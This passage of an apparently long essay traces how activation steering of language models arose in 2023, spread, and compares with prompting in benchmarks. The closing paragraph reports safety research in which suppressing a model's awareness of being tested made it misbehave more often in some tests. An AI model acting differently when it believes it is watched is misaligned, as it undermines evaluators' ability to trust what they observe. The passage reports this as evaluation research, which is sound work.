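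Sheng Liu and colleagues published In-Context Vectors in November. Like the work on task vectors, their method starts with a few examples of a task, such as rude sentences and their polite versions. It finds the main direction of the differences between the activations for inputs and outputs, then adds that direction to the activations at every layer. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, discussed below, lists the method as concurrent with task vectors, but it is more similar to Zou's reading vectors, since both subtract paired activations and then use principal component analysis.

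Concept Algebra, the earliest of the group, came out in February. Wang, Gui, Negrea and Veitch worked with diffusion models, which generate images by turning noise into a picture in many small steps. They used prompts that vary one concept, such as artistic style, to find the directions in the network's output that correspond to it. At each step, they replaced the part of the output along those directions and kept the rest. Because the method edits the network's output, it resembles decoding-time control as much as activation steering. Veitch later co-wrote the proof about the causal inner product described earlier.

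### The year in order

The table lists the methods by the month they first became public, with the answers to the opening section's four questions for each method. It includes REMEDI, the trained method from Hernandez's group, because REMEDI predates the GPT-2 post.

| Month | Method | How it finds the vector | Where it acts | Fixed or varying | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Concept Algebra | Prompts that vary one concept | Output of an image network, every step | Varies with the image | A set of prompts |
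| April | REMEDI | Trained matrix | Last token of a name, one layer | Varies with the description | A training set |
| May | ActAdd | Difference between two prompts | First positions of the prompt, one layer | Fixed | One pair |
| May | Merullo's task offsets | Feed-forward output on a task | Residual stream, last token | Fixed | A few examples |
| June | ITI | Probes choose heads, averages give directions | 48 attention heads, every new token | Fixed | Labelled answers, from about 40 upwards |
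| July | Sycophancy vectors | Average difference over pairs | Residual stream | Fixed | Many pairs |
| October | Reading vectors | Main direction of paired differences | Several layers | Fixed | Usually 5 to 128 examples |
| October | Contrast vectors | Difference between two instructions | Several layers | Varies with the input | One pair of instructions |
| October | Function vectors | Sum of average head outputs | Last token, one layer | Fixed | Many example prompts |
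| October | Task vectors | Activation on an example prompt | Replaces the last token's activation, one layer | Fixed | One prompt with examples |
| November | In-Context Vectors | Main direction of paired differences | Every layer | Fixed | A few examples |

The order depends on what counts as publication. If only papers count, ITI came first, two months before Turner's preprint.

### ActAdd and ITI: one method, two findings

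Two groups make a discovery independently if neither learned of it from the other. Publication dates and citations are indirect evidence of this. A group may cite a paper it read only after having the idea, while finishing or revising its own paper.

Li's group and Turner's probably developed their methods independently. Turner and colleagues wrote in their August 2023 preprint that Li's group had "independently developed a similar method". The revised ITI paper cites the GPT-2 post among earlier work on changing a model's style, but ITI was first published only about a month after the post, which left little time to design the method and run so many tests. Li's group also had its own route to the idea. The revised paper groups ITI with earlier activation editing, including REMEDI and the Othello-GPT experiments that Kenneth Li had led, and traces the practice back to the Plug and Play Language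 Model.

Whether the two methods are the same is partly a question of algebra. Because the residual stream is a running total, the difference between its averages on two sets of texts is also a sum:

difference = Σ Q_h (mean⁺ − mean⁻ for head h) + feed-forward terms + embedding term

ActAdd takes the full difference in residual stream activations between a single pair of prompts and adds it at one layer. ITI keeps only the directions of the differences from 48 attention heads, rescales each direction, and adds it at that head's layer. Both methods therefore add a difference of activations to a frozen model, and ITI uses probes only to select the heads.

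The groups' findings differ more than their methods do. Turner's group showed that two words are enough to change the tone or topic of GPT-2-XL's text. Li's group showed that a direction fitted to labelled answers makes a model measurably more truthful, and that intervening on a few attention heads is enough. A reader could not have predicted either result from the other with much confidence.

This ambiguity may explain why Turner and colleagues classified ITI in two ways. Their August 2023 preprint gave ITI its own row, under linear probes, and the October 2024 version put it in the same row as ActAdd. The first classification reflects how ITI chooses its heads, and the second reflects how its best version chooses the direction.

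### Function vectors and task vectors: one finding, two methods

Todd's and Hendel's groups released their papers in the same month, too close together for either group to have copied the other. Hendel and colleagues cite neither Todd's work nor any of the steering papers. In a later version of their paper, Todd and colleagues describe Hendel's task-vector work as independent and concurrent.

Both groups did know of the paper by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. Hendel and colleagues call it concurrent, although it had come out five months earlier. By that standard, nearly every method in the table is concurrent with ActAdd, so the label "concurrent" alone is weak evidence that a group didn't know about earlier results.

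Later authors mostly treat the two results as one. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) says both groups "independently discovered" task vectors, which it defines as average activations on the arrow tokens. This definition is closer to Todd's starting point than to Hendel's single prompt. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) takes Hendel's version as the main one and lists function vectors as concurrent work. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) instead takes function vectors as the main method and describes task vectors as "an alternative account".

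The methods differ, though, because Hendel's group replaced an activation and Todd's group added to one. Replacing h with θ is the same as adding θ − h, so replacement removes whatever the activation contained before. Adding an average activation without subtracting anything has the same drawback as adding "Love" without "Hate", which may explain why Todd's layer average reached only 9.5% on GPT-J without examples. Neither paper compares replacement with addition directly, and their tasks and layers differ, so this explanation is untested.

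Hendel's conflict test shows that a model follows the vector even when the examples in its prompt conflict with it. Todd's search identifies a small set of heads that carry the information, which begins to explain how the vector forms, a question Hendel's group left open.

Some other work from 2023 was not independent. Zou and colleagues credit ActAdd and Rimsky's posts, and used a version of ActAdd as a baseline. Contrastive activation addition shares an author with ActAdd. Turner and colleagues describe later steering methods as successors to theirs, which fits these two cases. That description would not fit task vectors, whose creators were trying to explain in-context learning when they found an edit that steers a model.

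### Why several groups arrived at once

Shared precursors are the easiest explanation to document. Several of the groups cite the same earlier work, including Subramani's steering vectors, REMEDI, and the 2022 Contrast-Consistent Search of Burns and colleagues. Some researchers also contributed to more than one strand, including David Bau, who co-wrote the papers on Othello-GPT and function vectors, and Mor Geva, who co-wrote the 2022 work on value vectors and the paper on task vectors. These links make the similarity of the methods less surprising. But most of the precursors had been public for a year or more, so they don't explain why the results came within months of each other.

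New open models explain part of the timing. Li's and Hendel's groups used LLaMA, and Todd's, Zou's and Rimsky's groups used Llama 2 within months of its release by Meta in July 2023. Truthfulness is a natural target only for a model that has learned many correct answers, and the largest gains in the ITI paper came from models that follow instructions. However, Todd's group developed its method on GPT-J, which had been available since 2021, and Turner's experiment used GPT-2-XL, available since 2019, and needed nothing else that researchers lacked then.

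The availability of tools explains ActAdd less well than it explains the work on tasks. Todd and colleagues adapted causal mediation analysis, which other researchers had used since 2020 to trace gender bias and stored facts through language models. Hendel and colleagues inserted activations in a similar way and took their factual questions from a dataset that came out of that research in 2022. Both groups also used a 2020 technique for translating activations into words. ITI needed little beyond probes, and ActAdd needed only software that stores activations and adds them back.

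The growth of the field may matter as much as any of these. Simultaneous discoveries become likely when many people work on the same few models, and interest in language models rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. To take an invented example, if each group working on language models had a 2% chance of finding such a method in a given year, the chance that at least two groups would find it that year would be about 6% with 20 groups and about 60% with 100.

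Evidence for linear directions was also building up. Nanda's linear account of Othello-GPT came out in March 2023, and the ITI paper, which relies on linear directions throughout, acknowledges discussions with Nanda and Chris Olah. Nanda's work may therefore have influenced ITI, though the acknowledgment doesn't establish this. Turner's group arrived at ActAdd through work on a maze-solving network, while Hendel's group started from a question about learning theory. If models do represent many properties as directions, that explains why such different methods all worked, but it is a weaker explanation of why people tried them in the same year.

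## Why activation steering spread quickly

The 2023 papers drew followers faster than earlier papers on similar methods. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes a keyword search of abstracts from computational-linguistics venues and NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The number of papers on adapting language models that mention steering rose from 3 in 2020 to 188 in 2025. The search found 22 in computational linguistics and 6 at NeurIPS for 2023, so most of the increase came later.

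The search counts any abstract containing "steer", including those of papers that steer with prompts, and misses papers that use only another term, such as "representation engineering". Steering was also a small topic compared with prompting, which the same search found in 632 and 132 papers in 2023.

Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, surveyed more than 130 papers, over 100 of them from the previous year. The survey includes methods that change weights in order to change activations, so its scope is somewhat wider than activation steering. Its detailed statistics cover 87 papers published before September 2024. Of these, 60 are mainly about improving the method, 22 about applying it to a problem, and only 3 about evaluating it.

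### Software, demonstrations and company use

Turner's group ran its GPT-2 experiments with TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing activations that Neel Nanda had released in 2022. Simpler tools followed. In January 2024 the programmer Theia Vogel published repeng, a Python library that computes vectors much like those of Zou's group, and advertised that it took under a minute. That March, llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, added support for such "control vectors". *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* lists two more libraries, llm-steer and steering-vectors, but notes that they don't yet handle very large models split across several processors.

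The best-known public demonstration was Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude, which anyone could talk to for 24 hours in May 2024. It was a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which the company had clamped a sparse-autoencoder unit that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and it brought up the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects. The vector came from a sparse autoencoder rather than a pair of prompts, but the demonstration showed a wide audience that changing activations could change a commercial model's behaviour.

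Companies wrote a small share of the early literature. Of the 87 papers counted by Wehner and colleagues, academics alone wrote 58 and industry researchers alone wrote 8. Anthropic's sparse-autoencoder work was the only research in their survey on a proprietary, state-of-the-art model. In 2025 researchers in an Anthropic programme published persona vectors, which are average activation differences for traits such as sycophancy. Outside researchers can sometimes repeat company work quickly. In an April 2026 LessWrong post, listed in GreaterWrong's *activation engineering* index, one person described partially replicating an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts in a day, using a public code repository.

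### What the earlier methods lacked

The Plug and Play Language Model also left the model's weights unchanged, and it had public code and striking samples. Later researchers mostly used it as a baseline to beat, and few extended it directly to dialogue or rewriting. In 2022, Subramani's group simply added their vectors to activations. The field adopted the group's term "steering vector" but not its procedure for finding the vectors.

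Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) point out in *Steer Like the LLM* that both methods find a new vector for every query. The methods of 2023 mostly used one vector for many inputs. The table lists this and other differences.

| | Plug and Play (2019) | Optimised vectors (2022) | Activation differences (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Several backward passes per token | Up to 500 gradient steps per sentence | Forward passes on the examples |
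| Reusable vector | No | Only with a sentence's own vector | Usually |
| Data | A word list or labelled texts | Sorted sentences, as few as 10 per class | One prompt pair or more |
| Main models | GPT-2 | GPT-2 | GPT-2, then Llama and its chat versions |
| First audience | Researchers in text generation | Researchers in text generation | Also AI safety researchers |

Activation steering took little time and compute, but this cannot fully explain why it spread quickly. In 2023, a person with a new idea for a vector could test it in minutes, while the earlier methods needed a new optimisation for each text. However, the neuron methods of Suau's group in 2020 and Geva's group in 2022 had already avoided gradients, produced reusable edits and worked on models that anyone could download. Neither led to anything like the growth after 2023.

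Researchers also went beyond the version of steering that needed the least data and compute. Most experiments in the survey by Wehner and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 examples, not two prompts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods but does not include activation addition from a single pair. The closest method uses the difference of averages over many examples. Several others train a vector, or a whole auxiliary network, by gradient descent. The small amount of data and compute required helps explain why so many people tried steering in 2023, but not why the number of papers kept growing as the methods came to require more.

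The timing of its spread better fits the release of capable open models. Eight of the ten most-used models in the survey belong to or derive from the Llama family, and nine of the ten have between 7 and 13 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end gaming graphics card. University groups could therefore run experiments that no commercial interface allowed. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) developed the steering code for *Steering LLMs?* on one such card, using a model with 9 billion weights.

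Newer open-weight models contained more knowledge and produced better text than earlier ones, which made more properties worth steering. Training on human preferences seems to have mattered less, since 164 of the 229 experiments in the survey used models without it.

Ready-made tools probably helped activation steering more in its later growth than at its start. TransformerLens existed before May 2023, but repeng and llama.cpp's support for steering came after the main methods, and people presumably wrote them because those methods had attracted interest. Such tools then let others try steering without writing code to intercept a model's activations.

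### Directions, examples and an interested audience

The idea that models represent properties as directions gave steering a simple explanation. If honesty is a direction, adding that direction should make a model more honest. There was also a theoretical argument for a vector that many researchers were already using, the difference between the average activations of a group with a property and a group without it. *Steering* (Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii, 2024), lecture notes from David Bau's laboratory, describes a paper by Singh, Ravfogel and others which shows that, if only a constant shift is allowed, adding this vector is the best way to make the average of the group without the property match that of the group with it while moving each activation as little as possible.

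Linear directions were already a familiar idea in 2019, since word-vector arithmetic had made them famous in 2013. By 2023, there was new evidence that transformers use such directions. The linear explanation may also be popular partly because of steering, since each successful vector looked like support for it. Researchers have also kept publishing steering methods that don't move activations in a straight line. The comparison by Yang and colleagues includes one that rotates activations and others that move them along curved paths.

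The examples were easy to run but harder to reproduce well. IBM's *Activation Addition (ActAdd)*, a notebook for the company's steering toolkit, runs two of the 2023 vectors on GPT-2-XL with a few lines of code, using the published layers and coefficients on four prompts. With "Love" minus "Hate", the continuation of "My favorite thing about life is" repeats "I love my life" until it stops, and the continuation of "I hate you because" is only "and love". With the vector for talking constantly about weddings, two of the four continuations mention a wedding, and one of the others is about a flight to San Francisco.

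A reader could see an effect within minutes, even if it was rough. But the Plug and Play Language Model also had a public notebook and memorable samples, and it had less influence than we would expect if quick results were enough. The main difference was that the 2023 demonstrations were easier to adapt. A reader could replace "Love" and "Hate" with two other words without knowing anything about classifiers or gradients.

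The clearest difference between 2019 and 2023 is interest from AI safety researchers. The Plug and Play Language Model came from a company laboratory working on text generation, although its creators also tried to reduce toxicity. Turner's group presented steering as a possible way to control what a capable model tries to do. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, lists Thiergart, Udell and Mini as alumni in its entry for the paper by Turner and colleagues. The group posted its maze study on LessWrong in March 2023, two months before the GPT-2 results, and the post has since received 336 points and 28 comments.

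This community also supplied money and further work. AI Safety Camp, another training programme, supported a second survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025). Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, helped pay for the benchmark that later challenged steering's reputation. Meg Tong and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic co-wrote the paper on contrastive activation addition with Rimsky and others. The forum has published posts on steering every year since 2023. In one from July 2024, a reader reported finding more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that all make a model write code.

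These causes overlap, and comparing a few methods can't show how much each one contributed. Three were present in 2023 but not in 2019: capable open models, an audience that wanted control over a model's goals, and a reusable vector that anyone could make from a few texts. The neuron methods had something close to the reusable vector but lacked the models and the audience, which suggests that those two explain much of the spread. The general growth of language-model research after ChatGPT must also account for part of it.

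### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Early comparisons seemed to show that steering controlled models better than the alternatives, which would largely explain its spread if true. Wehner and colleagues collected about 20 papers that compare representation engineering with prompting, and others that compare it with fine-tuning and decoding-time control. They concluded that it tends to be the most effective of the four.

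Most of those comparisons, however, came from papers that proposed or applied a steering method, and the researchers had more reason to tune their own method than the prompt they compared it with. A benchmark designed to compare all the methods on equal terms did not come out until January 2025, and its results were nearly the opposite.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used 500 concepts for each of four settings, two layers in each of two instruction-following models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Every method had to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary instructions. For each concept, the supervised methods could learn from 144 short examples, half of them with the concept. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether the concept appears (C), whether the answer responds to the instruction (I), and whether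 it is fluent (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score is zero if any of the three scores is zero, so an answer that mentions the bridge well but ignores the instruction gets zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering vector, chose the best one for each concept using half of the instructions, and scored it on the other half. For prompting, a language model wrote a short prompt about each concept.

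They also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen text with the concept above a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained edit to activations) | 0.741 | not tested |
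| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse-autoencoder unit | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

If every successful answer had earned 2 points, the difference of averages would have succeeded about one time in eight and prompting nearly half the time. The probe was almost the best method for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. The 2023 studies had found the same on a few concepts, and this test repeated the result on 500. Fine-tuning all the weights scored 0.676, but Wu and colleagues had the resources to test it only on the smaller model and 20 concepts.

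Wu and colleagues group LoReFT with fine-tuning methods, although it trains a change to the model's activations and leaves the weights frozen. It counts as activation steering under the opening section's definition, so a steering method came second, but with a more complex design than the 2023 methods.

Prompting also gained much more from a larger model. Its score rose from about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B to about 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while the difference of averages stayed between 0.16 and 0.32 in all four settings. Turner, by then at Google DeepMind, had met the same problem on much larger models. In January 2025, he and three colleagues reported on vectors they had fitted to preference data for Gemini 1.5. The vectors raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10% on the first versions of the model, with little harm to other abilities. But prompts worked much better on the updated versions, the vectors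 no longer beat them, and the team ended the project.

### Objections to the benchmark

Steering may have scored poorly partly because of how Wu and colleagues built the test. They took the concepts from automatic labels for sparse-autoencoder units, which they acknowledge lean towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that the concepts are not sorted by subject or level of detail, and that the test instructions are sampled at random rather than designed for each concept.

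Jørgensen and Hansen tested the effect of the labels. They matched sparse-autoencoder units in Gemma-2-9B to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, so that a unit active on posts tagged "baseball" got the label "baseball". They kept at most the 50 best matches per forum and chose a steering strength for each unit. In several forums, the units then scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. Prompting also improved, probably because the new labels were easier to understand, and it still scored higher than the units.

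Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that poor labels had hidden much of what the units could do. But they kept only the units that had a good match, so the result does not show that a user who starts with a concept will find a unit for it. They also argue that prompting is a hard baseline for any intervention, since developers train chat models specifically to follow prompts. GPT-2-XL had no such training, so the first demonstrations compared steering with much weaker prompting than later users had available.

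### A steering method that copies prompting

In 2026 Heyman and Vandeputte, at Nokia Bell Labs, narrowed the gap by treating a prompt as a kind of steering. They ran a model on the same answer with and without an instruction such as "be sycophantic" and subtracted the activations at each token. The difference was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas the usual vector adds the same amount everywhere. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation h at each token:

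h → h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Training adjusts the direction v, the weights w and the number b so that the steered activations match those the prompt produced, using only cases where the prompt worked. The strongest version does this at every layer. The user can still adjust α.

The table compares this version with prompting and with a difference of averages added at one layer. For personality traits such as sycophancy, Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the strength until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, then scored the trait from 0 to 100. For formatting instructions, such as writing in a given number of sections, the figures are the share of instructions obeyed, averaged here over four models. The difference of averages in the formatting row uses an adaptive strength.

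| Test | Prompting | Difference of averages | Trained to copy prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench, Gemma-2-2B | 0.731 | 0.178 | 0.871 |
| AxBench, Gemma-2-9B | 1.075 | 0.322 | 1.120 |
| Traits, Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 28.9 | 92.5 |
| Traits, Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 30.2 | 96.4 |
| Traits, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 34.8 | 83.9 |
| Formatting instructions | 71.7% | 29.7% | 58.9% |

Most of the method's leads over prompting are small, and it did much worse than prompting on formatting. One direction per layer seems too little for some formatting instructions, since training barely reduced the error on them. On Gemma-2-2B, the method scored higher on the benchmark but gave less relevant answers. Still, it did far better than the difference of averages on every test.

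Yang and colleagues then tested for more kinds of damage. They compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, measuring 15 properties that included knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to attempts to bypass safety training. They ran each method at a range of strengths and plotted how strongly the concept appeared against the average loss on 11 measures of side effects. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage.

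The results for English prompts on the smaller model show the trade-off. All three measures run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Trained to copy prompting, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the concept usually appeared about as strongly as in English, but answers lost more relevance under 11 of the 13 methods compared. Prompting kept all of its overall benefit, while the difference-of-averages method kept less than half.

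The ranking depends partly on weighting all eleven side effects equally, and a user who cares only about the concept could reasonably prefer the trained method. Both Gemma models are small and date from 2024, but the Gemini result suggests that prompting becomes harder to beat as models improve, so there is little reason to expect a reversal at larger sizes. Reliability is another weakness. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites evidence that a vector that works on some inputs can have a weaker or opposite effect on others.

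Performance therefore explains little of why steering spread. Some researchers may have taken up steering in 2023 and 2024 because they believed it outperformed prompting. But the number of papers kept growing in 2025, after the benchmark had shown that the simple steering methods performed far worse than prompting.

### Uses that do not depend on winning

Steering gives a user better control over strength than prompting does because, unlike a prompt, it has a coefficient that the user can raise gradually or turn off for a single request. Yang and colleagues consider this the main remaining advantage of steering, because it lets a user push a concept further than prompting can, with a known tradeoff.

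Steering and prompting also work together, so people who can already edit activations often don't have to choose between them. Heyman and Vandeputte found that adding a trained vector at one layer, when the prompt also contained the formatting instruction, raised the average share of instructions that the four models followed from 71.7% to 87.9%. The answers became slightly less coherent, most of all for Mistral-7B.

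A vector can also correct a mistake that no obvious instruction would fix. Loftus and colleagues describe a study by Lucchetti and Guha on models that fill in missing type labels in code. Renaming a variable doesn't change what a program means, but it can make the model choose the wrong type. Lucchetti and Guha averaged the differences in activations between the original and altered programs, and adding this average to the model's activations restored many correct answers. The method worked about as well as fine-tuning, and vectors from Python also corrected errors in TypeScript.

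Other researchers use steering to produce data. Deshpande and colleagues use it to generate varied synthetic examples of bad answers for training detectors of unsafe text. The same vectors can also serve as detectors, since the difference of averages had the highest detection score in Wu and colleagues' benchmark.

Interpretability researchers use the change in output as evidence of what a unit does. If a unit seems to represent baseball, and clamping it produces text about baseball, this shows that the unit influences the model and that its label is not just an accident of the texts someone examined. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage", and such damage is acceptable in an experiment but makes steering a poor choice for a product.

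Safety evaluations use steering in a similar way. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and telling it that the situation is real could make it more likely to detect the test. In its September 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described suppressing internal representations linked to the model's awareness of being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests.
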